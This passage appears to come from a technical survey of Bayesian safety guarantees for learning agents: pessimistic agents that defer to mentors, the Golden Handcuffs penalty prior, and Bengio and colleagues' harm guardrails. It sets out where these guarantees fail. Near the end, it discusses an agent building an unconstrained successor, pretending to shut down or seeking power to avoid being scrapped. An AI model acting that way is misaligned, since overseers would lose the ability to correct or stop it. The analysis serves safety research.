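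Berk's result holds only under certain conditions, so the experiments do not contradict it. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the closest models in much larger classes, under conditions on the size of the class and on the prior weight near those models. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples in which the usual condition on prior weight near the closest model is not sufficient for concentration.

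Grünwald and van Ommen propose learning more slowly. Their method, SafeBayes, raises each model's probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 before updating, and chooses the power according to how well the resulting posteriors would have predicted the data. It did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian learning when the models were correct and far better when they were wrong. Slower learning does not always solve the problem, though. With the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, a fixed power of 0.4 raises the lead needed for 99% certainty from 12 to 29, and the random walk still passes 29 in both directions infinitely often.

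### When behaviour selects the wrong model

An agent's actions can affect which wrong model is closest to the true environment. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe situations where the agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief, and its belief best fits the data that this behaviour produces. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior follows the models that fit best given how often the agent has taken each action so far.

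*Epistemic Traps* (2026), which explains AI misalignment as a result of misspecification, gives a simple example. An agent has two actions, and all its models assume that their success rates add up to 100%. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 80%. An agent that always takes the first action learns that it succeeds 60% of the time. It infers that the second would succeed only 40% of the time, so it keeps taking the first. Its predictions about the action it takes are accurate, so it gets no evidence that its models are wrong.

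### The pessimistic agent without a true model

Pulling the lever from the earlier example permanently raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.9 per step and vents gas into the building next door. Nobody has pulled it yet, and the mentor never will. The control panel also has a light, which does not affect the rewards and stays green forever in the true environment.

The agent's models differ only in their predictions about the light. Model k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, predicts green for the first k observations and red from then on. They all correctly predict the rewards, including the effect of the lever. Each model also has a worst-case copy for the event that someone pulls the lever. Model k has a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Its copy's weight is smaller by a further factor of 2ᵏ, so it is proportional to 4⁻ᵏ.

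Every model has its copy in the class, as the theorem requires. But no model is true, because each one eventually predicts red.

Observing green n times rules out every model with k below n. The remaining originals have a total weight proportional to 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, and their copies have one proportional to (4/3) × 4⁻ⁿ. The copies together therefore weigh (2/3) × 2⁻ⁿ times as much as the originals. This ratio is 1/3 after one observation, 1/24 after four and 1/1,536 after ten.

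Suppose β is 0.99. After ten observations, the originals have about ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on of the weight, and the top seven add up to 99.15%. The heaviest copy has 0.05%, so the agent keeps seven originals and no copies. The last copy drops out even earlier, after eight observations at the latest. From then on, pulling the lever has a worst-case value of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for ordinary work. No mentor-model in any of the agent's environments could earn more than 0.9, so the agent doesn't defer. It pulls the lever by the ninth step.

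The copies eventually drop out for any β below 1, and raising β only delays this. When β is 0.99999999999, they drop out within 40 observations. SafeBayes would not help, because these models assign only the probabilities 0 and 1, which stay the same when raised to a power.

Now suppose model 20 is true, so the light turns red at the 21st observation. That observation eliminates all models with k above 20, and earlier observations have eliminated those below. Only model 20 and its copy remain, and the copy stays 2⁻²⁰ times as likely as the original as long as nobody pulls the lever. The copy's prior weight is about 7 × 10⁻¹³. If 1 − β is smaller than that, the agent keeps this copy from the first step on and never pulls the lever.

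In both cases, the ratio of each copy's weight to its original's stays fixed, as in Cohen and Hutter's proof. But without a true model, weight keeps moving to originals whose copies were less likely from the start. A true model stops this because its weight cannot keep shrinking.

The agent gives green a probability of only about ½ at every step, however often it has seen green before. If its class contained a true model that predicted with certainty, the agent could be this unsure only a limited number of times. Its continued uncertainty therefore suggests that the class contains no such model, but the agent's rule for choosing actions doesn't take this warning into account.

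The prior in this example is artificial. If every copy were a tenth as likely as its original, the copies would together hold 1/11 of the weight forever, and a 99% pessimistic agent would always have to keep at least one copy. The counterexample proves that a class with all the right copies is not enough by itself, but leaves open whether some condition on the prior could replace realisability.

### Is a class of all programs enough?

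Cohen and Hutter address the worry about realisability by suggesting a very large model class, the set of all semicomputable environments. They say this class would make their assumption "innocuous". An environment is semicomputable if a program can compute lower estimates that converge to its probabilities, though there may be no way to tell how close the estimates are at any point. If a computer could in principle simulate the whole physical world, the true environment is in this class.

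This is a good defence against the light that stays green, because a very short program describes that light. But a program that describes a whole world is likely to be long, so its prior weight would be tiny and β would again have to be unreasonably close to 1.

The safety theorem also uses a smaller class of models, limited in time and memory, so designers would have to guess how much computation the world requires. A higher guess makes the class more likely to include the true environment, but the agent then needs more computation.

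AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, maximises its expected reward over all semicomputable environments, but no program can carry out its calculations exactly. A real agent has to use a class of environments that it can compute with. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that no such class can be expected to contain a complete description of the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. They propose working with sets of incomplete models instead.

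### Worlds that contain the agent

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real agent is embedded, meaning that it runs on a computer inside the world. Its processor heats the room, and someone could damage its memory or rewrite its program. A complete model of its world would have to include the computer running the model.

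Other agents create a similar problem. Suppose each observation is 0 or 1, and a rival can calculate the probabilities our agent assigns to the next observation and always produces the one the agent considers less likely. The agent then assigns each observation a probability of at most ½, and the first 20 together a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, which is slightly less than one in a million. But if the agent had given a model of this rival a prior weight of one in a million, it would have to assign those 20 observations a probability of at least one in a million. A smaller positive weight leads to the same contradiction after more observations. So no Bayesian agent can have this rival in its model class.

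The rival only needs to be able to run a copy of the agent. Developers are close to being such a rival when they test a copy and then write new tests designed to surprise it.

An agent that considers all programs within some time limit usually needs more time than that limit to run, so a world containing a second agent like it is outside the class of environments it considers. No ordinary program can calculate AIXI's predictions, so rivals that are ordinary programs cannot use those predictions against it. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is not semicomputable, so an environment containing another AIXI is also outside AIXI's class.

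Wyeth and Hutter studied an embedded agent like AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same laws as the rest of the world. In their test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, the agent never properly learns this rule, because the probability it assigns to the full record of rewards tends to 0. No program can produce such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose one. They also found that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 restores learning in all deterministic environments. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the simplest design for an embedded agent, but it does not prove that embedded agents cannot learn.

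### Agents that can model each other

Game theorists met this difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, if each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy alone. But the other players are also choosing the best strategies given their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

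Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Kalai and Lehrer, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set step, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. A player who is confident that the other will first defect at step 50 does best to start defecting at step 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But neither player can consider any other kind of behaviour.

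For large classes, the obstacle is the rival who does the opposite of what the agent predicts. A reflective oracle, a hypothetical device, removes this obstacle. It answers questions such as "Is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. If the probability is exactly 50%, it may answer at random. For example, a program could use the oracle to predict its own output and then give the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle has to answer yes half the time and no half the time. The program then gives each output with probability ½, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

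Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used this device to build a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. Each agent's class then includes the world it is in, including the other agents in it. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, completed the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can follow and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class.

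Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no such class existed. One, by John Nachbar, assumes roughly that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that always picks actions the randomised one is reasonably likely to take. The new class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that goes through the list of all programs and, at each step, uses the oracle to find out what the next program would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes a different action from this one at some step.

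Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility theorem by adding small random amounts to the players' rewards. Rational players randomise only between actions that are exactly equally good, and the random amounts make exact ties occur with probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class is countable and so cannot include rewards shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs to produce exact ties.

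These results show that a Bayesian agent can have a true model of a world that contains other agents as capable as itself, but they are much less applicable to an agent that someone might build. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce answers that eventually become correct, though there is no general way to tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter see this as an advantage over AIXI because it suggests a way to approximate the agent, but they call the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation.

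All the players must also use the same oracle, although there are many. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in the real world. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of the same culture or for the parts of a single mind.

Finally, a grain of truth does not make an agent safe. When the players do not know the game, Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for players that use Thompson sampling. Each player draws a model with probability equal to the model's posterior weight, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. They use Thompson sampling because ordinary Bayesian players may consider exploration too dangerous and so fail to learn what they need. In the earlier two-model version of the lever example, where the true model has a weight of 0.9, a player using Thompson sampling would pull the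 lever at the first step with probability 0.9.

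## Replacing a true model with a rich enough prior

In the example with the indicator light, weight kept moving to models whose worst-case copies were less and less likely, until the pessimistic agent ignored every copy. A prior under which the copies cannot become negligible solves this problem without requiring a true model. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent, Golden Handcuffs, has such a prior. It is never the first to cause a sufficiently simple event, whether or not the true environment μ is among its models. The proofs that it becomes competent and independent do assume that μ is among them.

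### A penalty that never comes

The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models can also predict a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The operators never give this reward. The agent maximises its expected value averaged over all its models, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent considers the worst case among the credible ones. Because L is so large, even a model with very little weight can affect the average.

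Suppose that models with a total weight of p predict a reward of −L forever if the agent follows some plan. The other models can give the plan a value of at most 1, so its expected value is at most

(1 − p) − Lp = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 999, this falls to −1 when p reaches 0.2%.

In the two-model version of the lever example, the true model had a weight of 0.9 and its worst-case copy a weight of 0.1. If the copy predicts −L instead of 0 after someone pulls the lever, pulling it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1L. Ordinary work is worth 0.6, so the agent doesn't pull the lever when L is more than 2.1. An agent that already expects good rewards from ordinary work can gain only a little from a new scheme but could lose much more.

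A mentor takes over either when even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less (the safety trigger) or during random exploration, which lets the agent learn from its mentors. At step t, the agent starts exploring with probability t^(−1/3), and it then follows a randomly chosen mentor for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

The periods when mentors are in charge become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99, a period that starts around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts for itself for only about 100 steps between periods. Mentors are therefore in charge about 70% of the time. Around step one trillion, they are in charge about 4% of the time.

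### How simple is this moment?

The safety theorem depends on how easily a program can pick out the present moment. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, illustrate this with directions for a driver. "Take the Nth exit" requires about log₂ N bits, while "take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far away the bridge is. They don't allow "take the last exit before the bridge", because a driver reaching that exit cannot yet know it is the last.

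A program reads an agent's history one symbol at a time from the beginning and may halt at some point. The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that halts after reading exactly that history. A program that halts when someone first pulls a lever is the same length whether that happens at step 10 or step 10 billion.

Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced stopping complexity in *Universal probability-free prediction*, where they sought a theory of prediction that needs no statistical assumptions. They represent a law of nature by the set of observation sequences that would refute it. In these terms, a moment has low stopping complexity if the latest observation or action broke a simple law, such as "nobody pulls the lever".

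Such moments are rare, because each program halts at most once in a given history and only 1,023 programs are shorter than 10 bits. So however long a history is, at most 1,023 of its moments have a stopping complexity below 10 bits.

A program can also pick out a moment by counting steps. Andreev and colleagues show that when a sequence is completely predictable, such as a light that is always green, no other method allows a much shorter program. A typical step number around one trillion takes about 40 bits to describe, but one trillion itself takes far fewer because it is a power of ten.

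Ebtekar and Cohen also use the stopping probability, which is the probability that a program written by flipping coins halts after reading exactly the history h. It includes every program that does this, not just the shortest. Each such program of k bits contributes 2⁻ᵏ, so a history with a stopping complexity of k bits has a stopping probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ.

### The safety theorem

The agent's prior also comes from coin flips, which generate an endless random program for a hypothetical universal computer. The computer reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. The prior probability of an environment is the probability that the random program behaves like it. Up to a constant factor, this is the prior that penalises long programs, applied to all semicomputable environments.

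Some of these random programs begin with a fixed instruction, i, which makes the computer assign the remaining bits alternately to two programs, p and q. Program p generates an environment in the usual way, while q reads the history as it grows. If q halts, the computer sets every reward from then on to −L.

How much weight do these programs have after a history h? The proof needs the probability that three things happen:

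1. The random program begins with i. If i is |i| bits long, this has probability 2^(−|i|).
2. Program p produces the observations and rewards in h, given the agent's actions. Since p is itself a random program, this has the same probability as h has under the whole prior, written ξ(h).
3. Program q halts after reading exactly h. This probability is the stopping probability of h, written M(h).

The three events depend on different coin flips, so their probabilities multiply. Bayes' rule then divides the product by ξ(h), which cancels the same factor in the product. The agent therefore assigns a posterior probability of at least 2^(−|i|) M(h) to receiving −L forever.

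By the earlier formula, the value of the best plan is at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−|i|) M(h). This is −1 or less whenever

M(h) ≥ 2^(|i|+1) / (L + 1)

In that case the safety trigger applies and a mentor acts. The same calculation works for a history that ends with the action the agent is considering. If the trigger does not apply, the best action has a value above −1, so the agent never chooses an action that would raise M to this threshold.

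To apply this to an event E, let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell whether the latest action has just caused E. A program that halts the first time E happens needs only a few more bits. When E has just happened for the first time, the stopping probability is therefore at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. It follows that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. The constant C does not depend on the event, the history or L.

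A larger L also covers repetitions of E, which Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not cover. The agent can cause E itself for the nth time only if n (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L × 2^(−K(E)−C). If L is 2²⁰ times larger than the corollary requires, mentors have to choose roughly the first 6,500 occurrences. In the chemical plant, the agent would then not be free to open the valve every day just because the operator had carefully opened it once.

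### What needs the truth and what does not

The true environment μ does not appear in this proof. The weight on the penalty comes from the way the computer runs random programs. The probability ξ(h) cancels whatever its size, but it must be positive for the posterior to be defined. Under this prior it is always positive, because some program prints the observations and rewards in h. The bound on the value uses only the highest and lowest rewards that the models can predict, and the final step uses only the agent's rule for choosing actions.

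The conclusion therefore holds on every history, with no probability of failure. It would hold even in a world that no computer could simulate, or against the rival who always produces the observation the agent considers less likely.

By contrast, the limit on how often the agent needs help does depend on μ. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger applies is at most

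L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

The proof compares the agent with a second predictor that makes the same predictions except that it rules out negative rewards. Whenever the agent assigns probability a to a negative reward that does not occur, the second predictor's logarithmic score gains at least a over the agent's. On average, the second predictor cannot score better than μ, and the agent's score is never more than ln(1/w(μ)) below that of μ. So the probabilities the agent assigns to negative rewards on the next step that do not occur add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)) in expectation.

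The limit is s times as large for penalties s steps ahead. Discounting averages over the values of s, with a mean of 1/(1 − γ), and the trigger can apply only if the discounted probability of a penalty is at least 1/L. The other factors in the bound come from this mean and this threshold.

Without a true model in the prior, false alarms may never stop. Suppose model k predicts a reward of 0.6 until step k and −L from then on, and has a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ. The true reward is always 0.6. Each uneventful step eliminates one model, and the next model then has half of the remaining weight. With L = 999, the agent always assigns probability ½ to disaster at the next step, so it always defers. If its prior had given the true environment a weight of just 0.001, it would start acting for itself after about 20 steps.

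Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee of competence also depends on w(μ). It bounds the expected sum, over T steps, of the squared shortfall in the agent's value relative to its best mentor at each step. This sum grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, so the average squared shortfall shrinks towards zero. The 2020 results gave no rate. Traps do not rule out a rate here, because the comparison with the mentor again starts from whatever situation the agent is already in.

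Safety requires a prior that makes the agent always give significant weight to the possibility of the penalty. For the agent to be useful, the prior must also let it eventually learn that the penalty isn't coming, and only this requires the true model to be in the model class.

### The same argument for the 2020 agent

Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses only the worst-case copy of the true environment, but the worst-case copy of any other model for event E would also make the agent avoid E. This suggests a different proof, which is not in their paper.

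Suppose that, on every history in which E has not happened, the worst-case copies together have at least a share c of the posterior. The other models then have at most 1 − c. If β is 1 − c or more, the models the agent keeps have a total posterior weight of more than 1 − c, so at least one of them is a copy, though not necessarily the same one at every step. The rest of the original proof applies unchanged, so the agent does not cause E first.

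This version needs neither a true model nor the martingale inequality, and it has no probability of failure. Some model must still give the observed history a positive probability.

Designers who can write a detector for E can construct such a prior from any other prior. They draw a model from the original prior and, with probability c, attach the detector to it. No evidence can distinguish a model from its copy with the detector until E happens, so the copies' share stays at c or above. For events that nobody has defined, designers can also draw the detector at random, as the instruction i does in the Golden Handcuffs prior. If the prior weights programs by length, a given detector adds about the same number of bits to each program, so the copies again keep a fixed share.

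Models that agree about everything until E happens have the same worst-case copy, even if they differ afterwards. A thousand models may share one copy, so its weight must be a reasonable fraction of their combined weight. Making each copy at least a fixed fraction as likely as its original is a weaker condition and is not enough. The prior in the indicator-light example did not meet even that condition.

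The required β can be much lower than in the original theorem, which needed 1 − β to be about 10⁻³⁰⁶ in the earlier example of a 1,000-bit environment. If the copies always hold 2⁻¹⁰ of the posterior, β = 0.9991 is enough, and the agent will certainly not cause E first. The proof that the agent eventually does as well as its mentor still requires μ to be in the class.

### The price in mentor time

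To protect against an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even ignoring the constant C. With γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit on the expected number of safety deferrals is

2¹⁰⁰ × 100 × 693 ≈ 10³⁵

This is an upper limit, but the safety corollary implies that the agent does need a great deal of help. "Step t has arrived" is an event that has never happened before, and every possible action at step t causes it. So if a program of 100 bits or less can recognise step t, a mentor has to act at that step.

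Describing the number t takes at most about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits, again ignoring constants. This is below 100 for every t up to 2⁸⁷, or about 10²⁶. At a billion steps per second, the mentors would be in charge for nearly five billion years. Even after that, the agent would hand over control at steps whose numbers are round enough to describe in under 100 bits.

Protection against every event of up to k bits requires mentors to handle at least about the first 2ᵏ/k² steps. If the designers want the agent to start acting for itself around step one million, the corollary can protect only against events of less than about 29 bits.

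The competence guarantee takes even longer to become meaningful. Real values lie between 0 and 1, so the squared shortfall is at most 1 per step. With one mentor and the same numbers, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the average squared shortfall stays above 1 until about step 10¹⁹¹.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar problem. A model in which rewards stop at step t is a worst-case copy for the event that step t arrives. If the agent keeps this model, every plan has a worst-case value of 0 at step t, so the agent has to defer.

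Designers could reduce this drawback by building some knowledge into the prior. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a language with a built-in command for detecting toxic gas would make gas leaks simple events. Designers who attach detectors to models by hand could also leave out detectors that only count steps. But the protection would then depend on the designers anticipating the right kinds of event.

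### Harm that comes later

The corollary covers an event only if a program can decide, from the history up to and including the latest action, whether that action has just caused the event. This requirement severely restricts the corollary's coverage of delayed harm.

Suppose the gas released by the lever takes two days to reach anyone. A program can recognise the simple event "someone has pulled the lever" at once, but it can recognise "someone has died" only when a report of the death reaches the agent. A mentor then takes over and may shut the agent down. Ebtekar and Cohen count this as a benefit, and it might prevent further deaths, but it comes too late to save the first victim.

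The event that matters most is "this action makes a death likely". Like the last exit before the bridge, it is identified by what comes after it. To detect it in time, a program must predict the action's consequences, which may require a model of the pipes, the ventilation and the people next door. If such a program takes 1,000 bits, as many as the environment itself, L has to be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Mentors would then have to handle roughly the first 10²⁹⁵ steps.

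The true environment μ therefore still matters, even though the prior does not have to contain it, because μ determines whether an action leads to harm. The corollary helps only if some sufficiently short program can compute whether the action leads to harm from what the agent has seen. If no program can, the corollary gives no protection against the action as such, however large L is.

However, a simpler event may be enough. Suppose every way of poisoning the neighbours begins with someone opening a valve to the outside, and the mentors never open one. If L is large enough for the event "someone opens an outside valve", the agent never opens one either, and the poisoning never happens. This works even if nobody has noticed that the valves matter. But it requires that some simpler event come before every version of the disaster, and that the mentors avoid that event even when it would be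 harmless.

### Harm that leaves no trace

The agent's history does not record all harm. If people die next door, where the agent has no sensors, and nobody reports the deaths, its history can be the same as if they had lived. "Someone has died" then cannot be defined as a set of histories, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A mentor's private knowledge can make this worse. Suppose the operator looks next door, sees that the building is empty and pulls the lever. The agent observes only the pull and the rise in reward. If L is just large enough for that event, the guarantee may no longer apply, and the agent may pull the lever the next day while people are in the building. "Someone pulls the lever while the building is occupied" would still be unprecedented, but no program could recognise it from what the agent has seen. A larger L would postpone the problem by requiring mentors to make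 the first few thousand pulls.

Recording more would help in such cases. With a camera next door, a program could distinguish an empty building from an occupied one, but it would need more bits to interpret the images.

### Good surprises and successors

The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. It cannot be the first to achieve any outcome that has a short description and requires abilities that no mentor has. The same L that stops it from venting gas might also stop it from making a medical discovery. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that the mentors are safe.

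They also extend the 2020 result about actions the mentor would never take, provided that L is large enough and short programs can describe the mentors. A short program could plausibly describe a simple backup controller, but one that predicted exactly what a human mentor would never do would be far too long for any practical L.

The agent might also build a successor that lacks the safety trigger and could keep acting after a mentor took over from the original agent. The corollary would prevent this if a short program could recognise the step that creates such a successor. But if the mentors write and run software every day, the individual steps may all have precedents, and recognising the dangerous combination may take a long program.

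The Golden Handcuffs agent could also have an incentive to interfere with human control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with an earlier kind of agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing, and so has no direct reason to protect or disable the button. But if that agent learns that people will scrap it when the button seems not to work, it may pretend to shut down, or seek power so that nobody can scrap it. The Golden Handcuffs agent similarly plans as if it will never hand over to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but have not proved, that it will be more robust. Their reason is that the trigger for handing over depends on the agent's own predictions, so a mentor can step in when something unexpected goes wrong.

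### From the ideal agent to a real one

No program can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior covers every semicomputable environment and no program can always determine whether the expected value has fallen to −1. Cohen and Hutter's limits on time and memory would make the calculations possible in principle, but they would have the same drawbacks as for the 2020 agent.

The safety proof does not need a true model, so an approximation could be wrong about much of the world and still be safe in this sense. But it must preserve the weight on the penalty after every kind of simple novelty. This requirement differs from accurate prediction and may even conflict with it, since real rewards are never negative and training for accuracy would teach a system to stop predicting the penalty.

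Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could help, citing research that suggests networks succeed partly because they approximate a preference for simple programs. They also mention that others have trained networks to make pessimistic predictions in a different context. A network trained this way might avoid many new dangers. But the theorem would cover it only if someone could show that the network keeps enough weight on the penalty in situations it has never encountered, and ordinary accuracy tests do not measure that.

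## Bounding the true probability of harm from an action

Both agents described so far avoid causing new events, whether or not these are harmful. Bengio and colleagues wanted to limit harm from any action, however often it has been taken before. They proposed a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent considers and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high under any plausible theory.

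A theory here is a model of the environment that also gives a probability of harm for any action in any situation. The system may observe harm, such as an injury in a hospital's records, or a separate program may judge it from the predicted outcome. The system also needs a source of information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

### Independent observations

The simpler of the two main results assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, like repeated tosses of one coin. If the true theory has positive prior weight and no two theories predict the same distribution, then with probability 1 the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1, so from some step N onwards it outweighs every other theory.

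The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the theory with the highest product. From step N on, the probability of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true probability, because its product is at least as high as the true theory's and its posterior weight is no higher.

Before step N the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and gives a 40% risk of harm, while a false theory has a weight of 0.9 and gives a 5% risk. The false theory has the larger product of weight and risk (0.045, compared with 0.04), so the guardrail reports a risk of 5% when the true risk is 40%.

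Calculating N requires knowing the true theory. For example, if accidents happen on 1% of trips, and a rival theory with a 2% accident rate starts with 1,000 times the true theory's weight, the true theory needs about 2,200 trips on average to reach equal weight. Its weight may later fall below the rival's again.

The condition that theories must predict different observations also matters, because two theories might agree about everything the system will observe but disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 40% risk of harm, while the other has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 20% risk. Multiplying weight by risk gives 0.12 for the true theory and 0.14 for the other. No evidence can change the ratio between the weights, so the guardrail may report 20% forever.

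### A bound for any kind of data

A learning agent's observations are rarely independent, because its behaviour changes as it learns. The more general result does not require independence, and it allows theories that make identical predictions. It relies on the same martingale bound as the proof for the pessimistic agent: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, w(μ).

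The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting set I^α. The combined weight is never more than 1, so the set includes every theory with a weight of α or more. It follows that if

α < δ × w(μ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at every step. Whenever it does, the highest probability of harm in the set is at least as high as the true one, for every action.

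For example, suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and assign an action risks of 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The weighted average of these risks is about 0.6%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and reports 2%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and reports 30%. If the guardrail blocks actions with a reported risk above 5%, it blocks this one only when α = 0.005.

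With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guardrail can then ignore a theory only after its weight has fallen below a twentieth of its starting value. If the true theory needs a 1,000-bit program and the prior penalises long programs as before, α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

This condition contains w(μ) but no separate factor for the complexity of an event, because the theories estimate harm directly and the proof needs no worst-case copies. Collecting data before the agent acts is therefore more useful here than in Cohen and Hutter's approach. If the data raise the true theory's weight to ½, α can be as high as 0.025 for the same δ. But data cannot raise that weight relative to a theory that differs from the true one only in its estimates of harm.

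δ covers the system's whole lifetime, while the risk limit applies to each action separately. Suppose δ is 5% and the guardrail blocks every action with a reported risk above one in a million. Over 10,000 actions, the probability of any harm is at most 5% + 1% = 6%. A limit this strict would block an action if even one theory in the set gave it a risk of two in a million.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that does not use the set. The bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ × w(μ). In the example with 1,024 theories, dividing by δ × w(μ) means multiplying by 20,480. Even a theory with a weight of 1% that puts the risk at 1% would push the bound above 200%.

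### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with 10 features that are either present or absent. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each actual reward varies randomly around this average.

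If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by considering them equally likely. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the acceptable risk:

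| Guardrail | Risk estimate | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's | Almost no deaths at strict limits, but many at a limit of 10% |
| Average | All theories', weighted by posterior | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones, and generally less reward than with the cheating guardrail |
| Independent-data | That of the theory with the highest product of weight and risk | Few deaths and little reward |
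| I^α | The highest in the set | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, frequent deaths when α is near 1 |

Even perfect knowledge of the risks did not prevent deaths at a 10% limit, because the risks add up over 25 steps. With α close to 1, the I^α guardrail rarely rejected anything. This raised the reward up to a point, but at the 10% limit, early deaths eventually reduced it. Middling values of α gave results similar to those of the average, sometimes with both less reward and more deaths.

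In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. When α was large, the highest risk in the set was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guarantee is very weak at those values. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guaranteed frequency is 1 − 1,024α, which is about 95% when α is 0.00005 and falls to zero when α is about 0.001.

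When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 50%. Its good overall record came from less dangerous arms. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a guardrail's safety, because underestimates matter most for the actions it should block.

The agent considers every possible list, so the true theory is always in the class. The experiment also draws each true list from the agent's prior, which makes the average perfectly calibrated, so that 10% of the arms to which it gives a 10% risk explode. The experiment therefore could not measure how much a cautious set helps when the prior is poor, which is when averaging would be hardest to justify.

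### Why the class must include the truth

The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem needs no true model because its conclusion concerns only the agent's record and which actions have precedents. A bound on the true probability of harm cannot work this way. For any history and any next action, some possible world produces that history and makes the action certain to cause harm. The guardrail's estimate depends only on the history and the prior, so it is the same in every world with that history. To be an upper bound on the true probability of harm in all of those worlds, the estimate would have to be 100% for every action.

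Any useful bound must therefore exclude some possible worlds. The assumption can be slightly weaker than realisability, because the set only needs to always contain a theory that does not underestimate the true risk. Including a theory in which every action is harmful would meet this condition, but the guardrail would then block every action.

Designers could instead add theories in which the first occurrence of any simple event causes harm, much like the worst-case copies. The guardrail would then block the first opening of a valve in a chemical plant. But if an operator opened the valve and the system observed no harm, that observation would rule out the theories that predicted harm from the first opening. If all the remaining theories put the risk of the next opening at 0.1% and the true risk were 5%, the guardrail would underestimate it by a factor of 50. The added theories can therefore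 protect against new events even when the prior contains no true theory, but they cannot correct the estimated risk of a familiar action.

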